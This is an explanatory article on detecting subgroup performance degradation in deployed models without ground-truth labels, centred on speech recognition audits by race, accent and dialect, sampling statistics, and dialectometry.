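# Detecting subgroup performance degradation in deployed models without ground-truth labels

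## Why a model can get worse for one group without its operator noticing

Subgroup performance degradation is a fall in a machine-learning model's accuracy for one group of its users or inputs. The group may be so small that the model's average accuracy hardly changes, in which case an operator who tracks only the average will not notice the fall. Some of the best-documented differences between groups come from automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text. ASR error rates vary with a speaker's accent, dialect, age and health.

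*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it enters at least partial working operation. From then on, the inputs come from real users, and nobody has prepared correct answers for them. A subgroup is any subset of users or inputs for which someone measures performance separately, such as speakers of Scottish English or people calling from cars.

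*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as degraded when its performance before deployment, M₀, exceeds its performance afterwards, M₁, by more than a tolerance the operator fixed in advance. For subgroup degradation, M₀ and M₁ are both the model's performance on that subgroup alone.

A gap is a difference between subgroups at one time, like the one Koenecke and colleagues measured between Black and white American speakers in five commercial speech recognisers in 2020. A recogniser can have a wide gap for years without degrading. A gap can also widen while results improve for everyone. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes an experiment in which a language model corrected automatic transcripts of conversations between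 children and adults. Error rates fell for both groups, but more for the adults. An operator needs to track both the gap and degradation, because a test for degradation won't flag a system that was always bad for one group.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). A scorer lines up the software's output with a reference transcript, which is a human transcript that the scorer treats as correct, and counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). With N words in the reference transcript,

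WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a caller says "she will call the clinic on Monday about the results" and the recogniser returns "she call the clinic on Sunday about all the results". The output omits "will", replaces "Monday" with "Sunday" and adds "all". Three errors over ten reference words give a WER of 30%. The wrong day and the extra "all" count equally, although only the wrong day is likely to make somebody miss an appointment.

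In speech recognition, the ground-truth label, the known correct answer used to score a model, is a reference transcript produced by a person. Speakers of some varieties of English (accents, dialects or other language forms shared by a set of speakers) would say "she call" where others say "she will call". If a caller says "she call" and the transcriber changes it to "she will call", a recogniser that outputs the caller's actual words is marked wrong. Lin and colleagues report that transcription rules on non-standard grammar and hesitations inflate error rates for speakers of non-standard varieties, and that annotators are less accurate with accents they do not share. Some of a measured gap between groups can therefore come from the scoring.

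### The arithmetic of an average

In a hypothetical speech recognition service, one group of users speaks 2% of all the words. The word error rate (WER) starts at 10% for that group and 6% for everyone else.

| | The group (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 6% | 6.08% |
| The group's WER doubles | 20% | 6% | 6.28% |
| It doubles while the rest improve | 20% | 5.7% | 5.99% |

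In the second row, the recogniser gets one word in five wrong for the group, up from one in ten, but the overall error rate has changed by only 0.2 percentage points. In the third row, the overall rate is better than at the start, so an operator reading the last column would report an improvement.

The rule behind the table is short. If the group's share of the words is p and stays fixed,

change in overall WER = p × (change for the group) + (1 − p) × (change for the rest).

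If a group makes up 2% of cases, a ten-percentage-point rise in its error rate adds only 0.2 points to the overall error rate. An improvement of about 0.2 points for everyone else cancels that increase, and routine updates could easily produce an improvement of that size.

Sampling error makes the rise even harder to detect. Suppose the operator pays for transcripts of 1,000 random recordings of ten words each. About twenty will come from the group. Even if every word were an independent trial, the standard error of the overall WER (roughly, how far the sample's figure typically lies from the true one) would be about 0.24 points, which is more than the 0.2-point rise. Errors cluster by speaker, so the real uncertainty is larger.

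The same arithmetic applies outside speech. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. That two-point difference may be clinically unimportant overall but still hide a harmful drop for some patients.

### The missing transcript

To fill in the table's middle columns for live traffic, the operator would need to know what each person said and which group they belong to, but it usually knows neither.

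The first reason transcripts are scarce is that they take so long to make. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) puts professional transcription of English at three to six hours of work per hour of audio, which costs $90 to $180 in the United States. At the low end of both ranges, a service that receives 10,000 hours of speech a day would need 30,000 hours of work and $900,000 to transcribe one day's audio. Other languages can take far more work. An earlier project in Bambara, a largely oral language of Mali, took an estimated 600 hours of work for ten hours of audio.

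Correcting a speech recogniser's draft transcript is quicker than typing one from scratch. In *Halving transcription time* (2025), a student who worked this way averaged 2 hours 19 minutes per hour of interview, compared with the usual five to ten hours by hand. But this method is riskier for an audit than for ordinary office use, because the corrector may leave the recogniser's plausible mistakes in place, perhaps most often when the accent is unfamiliar.

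In some fields, the operator can learn the correct answer by waiting. Customers report fraudulent card payments within days or weeks, and a patient's outcome may become clear after months or years. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". For a speech recogniser, it lasts until somebody transcribes the recording, because no later event reveals exactly which words the caller used. Listening to recordings can also intrude on privacy, since they may come from a kitchen or a doctor's office. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST publication raised the same conflict between monitoring and privacy for AI systems generally, and Rao and colleagues list both privacy and expense among the barriers to monitoring.

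### The missing group label

A voice request may come with an account number and a rough location, but no label for the speaker's dialect. Rao and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the lack of correct answers. Operators know little about who their users are, and need a way to learn more without capturing identifying information. Even speech collections built by researchers often lack such details. Lin and colleagues cite a count of 66 open collections, over a third of which lacked information on speakers' gender.

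The operator could ask users about their accent or run software that guesses it. The software can guess wrong, and either method can create records that the law treats as sensitive. European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. Accent is not on the list, but a label such as "African American English" comes close to recording ethnicity, and "dysarthric" (speech affected by poor muscle control) describes a health condition.

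The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets more organisations process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this exceptionally, and a new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. No other party may have access, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias, so an operator outside the high-risk rules can avoid the legal work of collecting group labels without breaching it.

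The operator needs both transcripts and group labels to compute each group's WER. Transcripts alone give it only an overall WER. If it has only group labels, it can compare how loud, long or noisy the groups' recordings are, but it cannot count errors.

### Confidence

Most outputs come with a confidence score, the model's estimate of the probability that the output is correct. The score's usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the model were well calibrated on every set of recordings, the operator could estimate its accuracy on any of them by averaging the confidence scores, without transcripts.

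But calibration is also an average. Suppose 2% of the outputs with 80% confidence come from our invented group. If that group's outputs are right only 60% of the time and everyone else's are right 80.4% of the time, overall accuracy is still 80% and the model passes the check. Something similar happens in speaker verification, where software checks a claimed identity against a voice. Lin and colleagues describe a system whose calibration deteriorated sharply for under-represented accents, even though its scores still separated matching voices from non-matching ones about as well as before.

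### What makes performance fall

Researchers distinguish three kinds of change in the data. In covariate shift, the inputs (here, recordings) change, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. In label shift, the mix of correct outputs changes, but the inputs that go with each output look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal swings in flu. In concept drift, also called outcome shift, the correct output for the same input changes.

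Singh and colleagues use these ideas to split a rise in average error into two parts. Let Z₀(x) be the average error on inputs like x in the old period and Z₁(x) the average error on them in the new one, and let E₀ and E₁ stand for averages over the old and new inputs. Then

total change = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The first term holds the old error rates fixed and measures how much higher the average error is on the new inputs, which is the effect of covariate shift. The second term keeps the new inputs and measures how much the error on them has changed. The same split works within a subgroup. Singh and colleagues warn that the two kinds of shift may not hurt the same people, so a single remedy may address only one of them.

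For a speech service, the practical causes look like this:

- **A changed user population.** The product launches in a new region, or spreads from office workers to their grandparents. What people talk about can change too, as when a football tournament fills the traffic with unfamiliar surnames. A change in the mix of groups can also raise a false alarm. If the group in the table grew from 2% to 10% of the words, with every error rate at its starting value, overall WER would rise to 6.4%. That is a bigger movement than the one from doubling the group's errors, and no group's service has degraded.
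- **Changed recording conditions.** Users buy different phones, or the operator alters how it compresses calls. Such changes do not fall evenly. Lin and colleagues report that telephone compression degrades female speech more than male speech, that background noise costs some groups more accuracy than others, and that noise-removal software can do further damage to speech it was supposed to help.
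- **A changed relation between input and correct output.** A company gives a product a name that sounds like an ordinary word, or a client changes its rules on writing down hesitations. The audio is the same as last month, and last month's transcript is now wrong. This is probably rarer in speech than in medicine, where a new guideline can change the right answer overnight.
- **A new model version.** Here the data can stand still while the software changes. Lin and colleagues cite work on small models that listen for set keywords, in which removing more than half of a model's weights to save space could sharply widen the gap between female and male speakers. In another case, a language model that researchers had trained to correct transcripts nearly doubled the WER on an unfamiliar collection of dysarthric speech, because it changed words that were already right.

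The operator knows the date of a new version and can compare it with the old one on the same recordings before release. The operator gets no notice of the other changes, and some are harder to detect without labels than others. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored it with substitute measures that needed no labels. The monitor detected covariate shift in every window but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. No monitor that uses only inputs could have detected that drift.

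False alarms are also common. A shift in the inputs may not affect overall performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice. Some methods try to flag only harmful shifts, but their guarantees depend on certain assumptions, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) acknowledges about its own method.

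Many operators do not monitor their models at all after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

Operators and researchers who check for subgroup degradation use three broad methods. Proxy metrics replace measured error with a quantity that needs no labels, such as confidence. Targeted audits run the model on speech collected or chosen to represent particular groups, and score the output against known transcripts. Sampling methods have people transcribe some live recordings, and try to choose the ones from which the operator will learn most.

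## Five commercial speech recognisers audited with sociolinguistic interviews

Auditors can get around missing transcripts and group labels by using recordings that already have both, which linguists have been making for decades. In a sociolinguistic interview, a researcher gets somebody talking about their town, school or family. A trained transcriber then writes out the conversation and files it with the speaker's age, gender, home and ethnicity. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran interviews like these through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They needed no access to the models' internals or to any company's live traffic.

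### Building two comparable sets

Koenecke and colleagues drew the Black speakers from three of the communities in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL): Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. These speakers use African American English, a variety with its own regular rules of pronunciation and grammar, to varying degrees. The white speakers came from a separate collection, Voices of California, and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County.

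From 217 interviews, the researchers selected adults with reasonably clean audio and extracted 5- to 50-second snippets in which only the interviewee spoke, about 4,400 for each group. They then standardised the transcripts so that spelling differences would not count as errors. They changed "gonna" to "going to" and removed fillers such as "um". They also changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser writes the word as some speakers of African American English pronounce it.

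Age and gender also affect error rates, so the two sets had to be similar in both. Koenecke and colleagues fitted a regression that used a speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length to predict whether the speaker was Black. The predicted probability is called a propensity score. They paired each snippet with one from the other group with nearly the same score, and dropped any snippet without a close match. This left 2,141 snippets in each group, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers, totalling 19.8 hours of audio.

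Matching discarded half of the audio. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, object to matching for this reason, because the discarded recordings still hold information. A regression on the errors can adjust for age and gender while using every recording.

### The size of the gap

The average WER across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest WERs, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Recognisers have improved a good deal since the audit, so the absolute figures are out of date.

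The two groups' results differed more than the averages show. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%, followed by Black women at 30%, white men at 21% and white women at 17%.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with what companies publish about their risks, includes this disparity among its cases. According to the study, the five companies did not disclose the disparity before or after the audit came out.

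The results also varied by place:

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | Cassette, 2004 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | 13 Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento | 17 white | Digital, 2014 | not coded | 18% |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | Digital, 2017 | not coded | 15% |

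Rochester is the odd one out. Its speakers are Black, but the recognisers handled them almost as well as the white Californians.

### Dialect density

To find out why, Koenecke and colleagues measured how much the speakers at each site used African American English. A linguist who knew the variety listened to 150 snippets, 50 from each CORAAL site, and marked every dialect feature they heard. The dialect density measure (DDM) is the number of those features divided by the number of words.

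One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist found five features in these 13 words. Three were in pronunciation: a dropped final consonant in "at", a "d"-like sound at the start of "that", and a weakened "r" in "Enterprise". The other two were grammatical: "name" without its plural "-s" and "done" to mark a completed action. The DDM is 5/13, or 0.38.

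The three sites rank in the same order by average DDM as by error rate. Men had a higher average DDM than women (0.13 versus 0.096) and a higher error rate. Most of the dialect features were in pronunciation, with an average of 3.5 per snippet, compared with 0.5 in grammar.

The measure depends somewhat on the listener. Two other sociolinguists each recoded ten snippets, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74. Scoring also requires a trained person, so an operator could hardly apply the measure by hand to live traffic.

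The 16-point gap between Black and white speakers is therefore an average over a particular mix of towns. If the researchers had recruited Black speakers only in Rochester, the gap would have been a few points. Whether race is the right way to define the groups is a separate question, and dialectologists have studied it for longer than engineers have.

### Words or sounds

Speech recognisers of that period usually had two main parts. An acoustic model identified the speech sounds in the audio, and a language model estimated which sequences of words were likely. The gap might have arisen because the acoustic model handled the sounds of African American English poorly, or because the language model handled its vocabulary and grammar poorly.

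Koenecke and colleagues first looked at vocabulary, because a recogniser can't output a word that is missing from its word list. The companies' lists were secret, so the researchers approximated each one by collecting every word that system produced in the study. The approximate lists contained 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke.

They next tested how predictable each group's sentences were, using a quantity called perplexity. For a text of N words x₁ to x_N,

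perplexity = exp( −[1/(N − 1)] × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs from the second word to the last and P is the probability that a language model gives to each word after seeing the earlier ones. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Lower is better.

The commercial language models were also secret, so Koenecke and colleagues tested three public ones instead. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers' words. GPT-2's perplexity, for example, was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. Yet GPT-2 predicted some African American English grammar poorly, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and only 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers think the Black speakers' speech was more predictable overall partly because it contained fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280).

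For the last test, Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and my mother was a", and found 206 matched utterances. The five systems' average error rate on these was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, still a ratio of about two to one. Since the words were identical, they concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, which the companies had probably trained on too little speech from Black people.

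That is good evidence about the average, but particular grammatical constructions may still cause errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) cites earlier work in which the dialect's habitual "be", as in "they be working", raised error rates.

In their own experiment, Mojarad and Tang studied two pronunciation features in older interviews from CORAAL's Washington collection, the simplified consonant cluster (saying "test" as "tess") and "-in" for "-ing". These pronunciations were associated with a WER two to four percentage points higher. Adding a language model cut the number of target words the recogniser got wrong from 12,734 to 8,283. The recogniser still did worse on the reduced pronunciations, even though they had trained the language model on transcripts of the same interviews.

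Two to four points is small next to a 16-point gap. Other pronunciation features, rhythm, pitch, or the recordings themselves could account for much of the rest.

### A different corpus for each group

The 2020 audit drew all its Black speakers from CORAAL and all its white speakers from Voices of California, so race coincides exactly with region, interview team and recording equipment. More careful matching would not have helped, because separating race from corpus would have required some white speakers from CORAAL or some Black speakers from Voices of California.

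The test with identical phrases has the same weakness. It removes differences in wording but not in recording quality, since a bad microphone can garble "and my mother was a" like any other phrase. A difference in the audio could therefore come from the speaker's voice or from the recording equipment.

Koenecke and colleagues discuss both problems. On region, they point out that error rates rise with dialect density, and that their two Californian sites had similar error rates despite being very different places. On equipment, they note that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette, but think this probably did not affect the main result. However, the human transcribers marked unintelligible passages more often in the CORAAL snippets (16%) than in the Californian ones (11%). The CORAAL audio may have been rougher, or the transcribers may have been less used to the dialect.

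Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) test the equipment question in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* and call the problem "confounding by provenance". A confounder here is something that affects error rates by itself, differs between the groups, and is not part of what the researcher wants to measure. Recording quality is a confounder if the towns with the most distinctive dialect also have the worst tapes.

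They ran Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, on CORAAL. Its WER on separate utterances from the Princeville tapes was 56%, about twice its rate for the two CORAAL sites in Georgia. Then they found a documentary film about Princeville, in which a crew with professional digital equipment had interviewed residents about everyday topics. Whisper's WER on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film was 29%.

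The drop is large for the same town and dialect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tape. People may speak more carefully in front of a film crew, and editors tend to keep clips that an audience will understand. How the researchers split the audio also matters. Whisper's WER on the Princeville tapes was 33% when it received whole interviews, including the interviewer's speech, and 56% when it received separate utterances. If the film's utterances are longer than those from the tapes, that alone could explain some of the drop.

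Other sites give mixed evidence. On whole interviews, the worst result after Princeville came from Manhattan's Lower East Side (27%), where interviewers recorded digitally but without a separate microphone for the interviewee. In Washington, Whisper's error rates were similar on an old tape collection (22%) and a newer digital one (20%).

Princeville also differs in its language. Li and colleagues trained small language models on each CORAAL site and tested them on the others. Most of these models predicted the Princeville transcripts less well than those from any other site. Because the models used only text, noise in the recordings did not directly affect this result.

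So the Princeville figure in the 2020 audit is a poor measure of how dialect affects a recogniser, and it probably inflates the 16-point average. The racial gap doesn't depend on that figure, since the Washington speakers, whom CORAAL's interviewers recorded digitally in 2016, had a median WER of 31%, against 18% and 15% at the Californian sites. Rochester's speakers were also recorded digitally in 2016, and Washington had both a higher dialect density and a higher error rate than Rochester. Li and colleagues had no white speakers in their data, so they could not estimate how much of the gap between Black and white speakers would remain with equal equipment, and they did not address the difference in region.

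### One region, sixteen speakers

The Pacific Northwest English corpus avoids the regional problem because all its speakers were long-term residents of Washington State. One University of Washington project recorded them all, and the speakers identified their own ethnic groups.

Wassink's (2021) talk *Uneven success* reports an audit of Microsoft's recogniser with 16 speakers from four of these groups. She counted errors on a list of linguistic features and found 1.6 per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for Black speakers, 6.3 for members of the Yakama Nation and 6.6 for Mexican Americans. An audit of only Black and white speakers would have missed the two groups with the highest rates.

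Scott, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested four other commercial systems on the same corpus, with these word error rates:

| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Mexican American | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
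| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The results come from the first author's master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (Scott, 2023), which describes the method in more detail. Scott ran the recognisers in July and August 2022. He discloses in the thesis that he worked for Amazon at the time, though not on its recogniser. The 2026 paper describes four speakers per group, but the thesis and one of the paper's tables list three Black, four white, four Mexican American and five Yakama speakers.

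With region and recording project held constant, Black speakers still had a higher average error rate than white speakers. The five-point difference is much smaller than the 16 points Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 2020 study used free conversation, while Scott's speakers read a fable and a word list aloud. The Mexican American and Yakama speakers also read a different word list from the other two groups, so their error rates in the table partly reflect the different material.

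To find out which sounds caused the trouble, Scott and colleagues also devised a phonetic error rate. They compared a linguist's transcription of the sounds each speaker actually made with the dictionary pronunciations of the words the recogniser wrote. They aligned the two strings of sounds and counted substitutions, deletions and insertions, as for WER. If a speaker says "test" without the final "t" and the recogniser writes "Tess", the word is an error under WER but not under the phonetic error rate.

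The phonetic error rates were 42% to 54% lower than the word error rates, depending on the system. Scott and colleagues took this to confirm that the acoustic models were the main source of bias. This is weak evidence, because a misheard word nearly always shares some sounds with the right one, so the phonetic rate would be lower even for a recogniser with no dialect problem. The measure can also penalise a correct transcription. If someone pronounces "pen" as "pin" and the recogniser writes "pen", the vowels don't match and the phonetic error rate rises.

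There is also little evidence on individual features. The thesis lists 1,854 errors by Apple's recogniser on the Black speakers' recordings. Only 13 of them coincided with one of the three dialect features common enough to study, such as pronouncing "caught" and "cot" differently. Across all the systems and groups, these features coincided with well under 1% of errors.

In *Uneven success*, their journal article on the Microsoft audit, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) attribute 20% of errors to such features. The difference probably comes from the type of speech recorded. Their recordings included conversation, where 70% of the errors in the Microsoft audit occurred, whereas people who read a word list to a researcher tend to pronounce it carefully. Scott names this as a main limitation of his thesis. An operator who audits with read sentences, which are easy to collect because the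 transcript already exists, risks missing much of the problem.

### Counting speakers

Three or four speakers per group is very few, even if each of them talks for an hour. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a rule for how many an audit needs:

n > 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ².

Here n is the number of speakers per group, δ is the gap the audit should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in a group. The two z values set the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real gap. With a gap of 10 points, a standard deviation of 15 points and conventional risks of 5% and 20%, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group for a test that looks for a gap in either direction, and about 28 for a test in one direction.

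More recordings per person give a better estimate of each speaker's error rate, but they don't reduce the differences between speakers, so their benefit is limited.

By this rule, detecting a five-point gap like the one in the Pacific Northwest would take about 140 speakers per group. Four per group would be enough only if speakers within a group differed from each other by about 2.5 points, which is possible for careful reading but would be surprising. Scott and colleagues report a highly significant result from a model that allows for speaker differences, but that result deserves some caution.

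The 2020 audit's result is better supported. Its published standard errors, about 0.4 points, seem to treat each snippet as independent, which makes them too small. But with 73 speakers in one group, 42 in the other and Herron's standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, and the gap is more than five times that.

Liu and colleagues show how badly an audit can go wrong if it ignores speakers. They simulated two groups with identical true error rates, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances. When individual speakers differed strongly, the usual method, which treats every utterance as independent, found a "significant" gap 42.6% of the time. It should have done so about 5% of the time. They propose a regression in which each speaker has an effect of their own:

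log(expected errors) = log(words) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of age, recording and so on.

This reduced false alarms to about 5%. Under the usual method, men were significantly easier to recognise than women in one test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, and significantly harder in the other. Neither difference was significant when the speaker effect was included.

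Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first, and then across speakers in a group, so that a talkative person doesn't dominate. They also recommend checking recording quality and text difficulty, and looking at combinations of traits. They criticise the 2020 audit for balancing age and gender separately but not together.

Herron and colleagues tried their advice on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings from Meta. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the collection in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. In it, 593 paid participants in the United States recorded themselves giving voice commands and stated their own age, gender, ethnicity and first language. Herron and colleagues ran three open recognisers on these recordings, and the results looked odd at first. Men had about twice the error rate of women, people aged 31 to 45 did worse than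 every other age group, and some groups of non-native speakers did better than native speakers.

Human voices change little in middle age, so a performance gap between two groups of middle-aged adults suggests that the groups differ in something besides age. In Fair-Speech, the men were much more likely than the women to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared only people who matched on every recorded trait except one, the overall differences by age and gender disappeared, but the gap for Black speakers remained. Among native English speakers, all three recognisers did worst on Black speakers.

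This result supports the 2020 finding with a different kind of evidence, because the Black and white participants here belonged to the same collection and gave the same kind of commands. It does not show how much of the difference comes from dialect, since nobody coded the recordings for dialect.

One of their recommendations is to exclude speakers with extreme error rates, because they think the cause is probably peculiar to the individual. Some Fair-Speech participants had a WER above 100%, which can happen when a recogniser inserts many words that nobody said. Excluding such speakers suits a researcher better than an operator, who would want to keep them in to find people the service fails.

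### Using an audit set on a live service

The most direct use of a set like this is to test every new version of the recogniser before release. Differences in recording source matter less when comparing versions. Tape hiss may explain part of the gap between Princeville and Sacramento, but both versions transcribe the same recordings, so hiss alone can't explain a rise in Princeville's error rate. The operator would still have to find out whether the new version had become worse at the dialect or at noisy tapes. The operator should also track the share of unusable transcripts in each group, because an average can hide a growing number of complete failures.

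Because the recordings are fixed, the audit score stays the same when a service spreads to a new region or its customers switch to a different kind of headset. The 35% error rate also doesn't estimate the rate for Black users of a voice assistant, because they give short commands to a phone and their mix of dialects will differ from that of 73 people in three towns. An operator could record commands instead, as Meta did, but it would still not know how many of its live users resemble each group in the test. It would also have no score for groups that nobody recruited. Fair-Speech, for example, includes no children or old people.

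Training a model on part of the audit set can make its score on the rest misleading. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on part of CORAAL and tested it on the rest. Its average WER fell from 34% to 27%, but on the documentary about Princeville it rose from 29% to 82%. An operator who had only the CORAAL score would have released the fine-tuned version as an improvement for Black speakers.

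## Accent labels in Common Voice, and what dialectology says about groups

In the American audits, researchers chose the groups, mostly by race or ethnicity. Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers who read sentences aloud, lets speakers label their own accents. Until about 2022, volunteers could only pick an accent from a list, but now they can also type a description in their own words. When Common Voice announced the change, it told volunteers that an accent can depend on where they have lived, which other languages they speak and "lots of other factors".

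Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, studied the 14,822 English profiles that gave an accent. Volunteers had written "Midwestern United States" alone in about ten different ways. After merging such duplicates, Reid and Williams had 164 distinct accents, only 16 of which came from Mozilla's list.

About two-thirds of the 164 named a place: 42 countries, 44 regions within countries, 10 cities, and 15 areas larger than a country, such as "Slavic". Others described the volunteer's language background ("non-native speaker"), how formal they sounded ("educated"), how strong the accent was ("little bit") or what their voice was like ("sultry"). One volunteer wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". RP is Received Pronunciation, the accent of the English upper class. Reid and Williams split this answer into a place, a named accent and a strength.

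A drop-down list can't record such answers because it allows only one choice from one set. The volunteers were answering several questions at once, and even the places overlap. Someone from Northumberland could truthfully choose England, Northern England or Northumbrian. The narrow labels also have very few speakers. "Midwestern United States" was one of the more common descriptions, with 17 speakers, while London had two and New York had one. An audit that needs about 35 speakers per group couldn't use any of these groups.

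Volunteers also still see Mozilla's list when they describe their accents, which probably makes them more likely to name places, and nobody checks their answers. According to Reid's post on Mozilla's forum, Reid and Williams later applied the same categories to Kiswahili, so the approach does seem to work in another language.

Some other speech collections record more about their speakers than Common Voice does. The Corpus of Regional African American Language, for example, gives each speaker's city, education and occupation. But of the twelve open speech collections that Reid and Williams examined, five had no accent information and none used a standard code for it. The existing codes are coarse anyway; the usual one for Australian English covers every Australian.

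### Lines on a map

Linguists use "accent" for pronunciation alone and "dialect" for pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary together. "Variety" covers both. By these definitions everybody has an accent, as Markl and Lai (2023) point out in *Everyone has an accent*, and the standard form of a language is one dialect among others.

Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* explains that the platform used to treat Congolese Swahili and Chimwiini as two accents of Kiswahili, even though they differ in grammar and vocabulary and their speakers would struggle to understand each other. Mozilla therefore added a level called "variant". It avoided the word "dialect" because people sometimes use it as an insult.

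Dialectologists have tried to draw boundaries between varieties since the nineteenth century. They began with single features. A fieldworker asks people in many villages to say the same word, marks the answers on a map, and draws a line, called an isogloss, between the places that use one form and the places that use another. Dialectologists traditionally took a bundle of isoglosses, where several run close together, as the border between two dialects.

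Isoglosses rarely coincide exactly, because sounds and words spread from different places, at different times and along different routes. A large dialect atlas yields thousands of isoglosses, so dialectologists have to choose which ones to use, and two who choose differently will draw different borders.

Dialects often have no sharp border between them. In a dialect continuum, people in neighbouring villages understand each other easily, but small differences add up until people from opposite ends may not understand each other at all. *Dialect areas and dialect continua* (2002) tested for a continuum by comparing pronunciation between each pair of 27 Dutch towns and villages. Geography accounted for 65% to 81% of the variation, which fits a continuum well.

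### From distances to groups

Comparisons like the Dutch one belong to dialectometry, which measures how far apart varieties are. In the early 1970s, the French linguist Jean Séguy counted all the isoglosses between two places instead of choosing among them, and defined distance as the share of atlas items on which the places differed. Later researchers compared pronunciations by aligning the sounds in two transcriptions of the same word and counting the differences, much as a scorer does with words for word error rate (WER). Averaging over many words gives one distance for each pair of places. In data from several languages, this distance grows with geographic distance, but ever more slowly.

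Software can then cluster the places into groups, but the groups depend on a cut-off that somebody has to choose. Take five invented villages along a road and four features:

| Feature | Arlow | Bexby | Corrin | Dunmere | Elsby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "h" in "house" | pronounced | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| "t" in "water" | "t" | "t" | catch in the throat | catch in the throat | catch in the throat |
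| Vowel in "cup" | unlike "put" | unlike "put" | unlike "put" | like "put" | like "put" |
| Word for a narrow lane | "alley" | "alley" | "alley" | "ginnel" | "ginnel" |

Two of the four isoglosses coincide, between Corrin and Dunmere. Let the distance between two villages be the number of features on which they differ. A common clustering method starts with every village on its own and keeps joining the two closest groups, using the average distance between their members:

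1. Dunmere and Elsby are identical, so they join at distance 0.
2. Bexby differs from Arlow by one feature and from Corrin by one. Suppose the software breaks the tie by joining Arlow and Bexby, at distance 1.
3. Corrin is on average 1.5 features from Arlow and Bexby, and 2 from Dunmere and Elsby. It joins Arlow and Bexby at 1.5.
4. The two remaining groups join at 3.

A cut-off of 1 leaves three groups: Arlow with Bexby, Corrin alone, and Dunmere with Elsby. A cut-off of 2 leaves two groups, because Corrin joins Arlow and Bexby. Nothing in the data favours either cut-off. The groups also depend on how the software breaks the tie. If it had joined Bexby to Corrin in step 2, a cut-off of 1 would still give three groups, but Arlow would be alone instead of Corrin.

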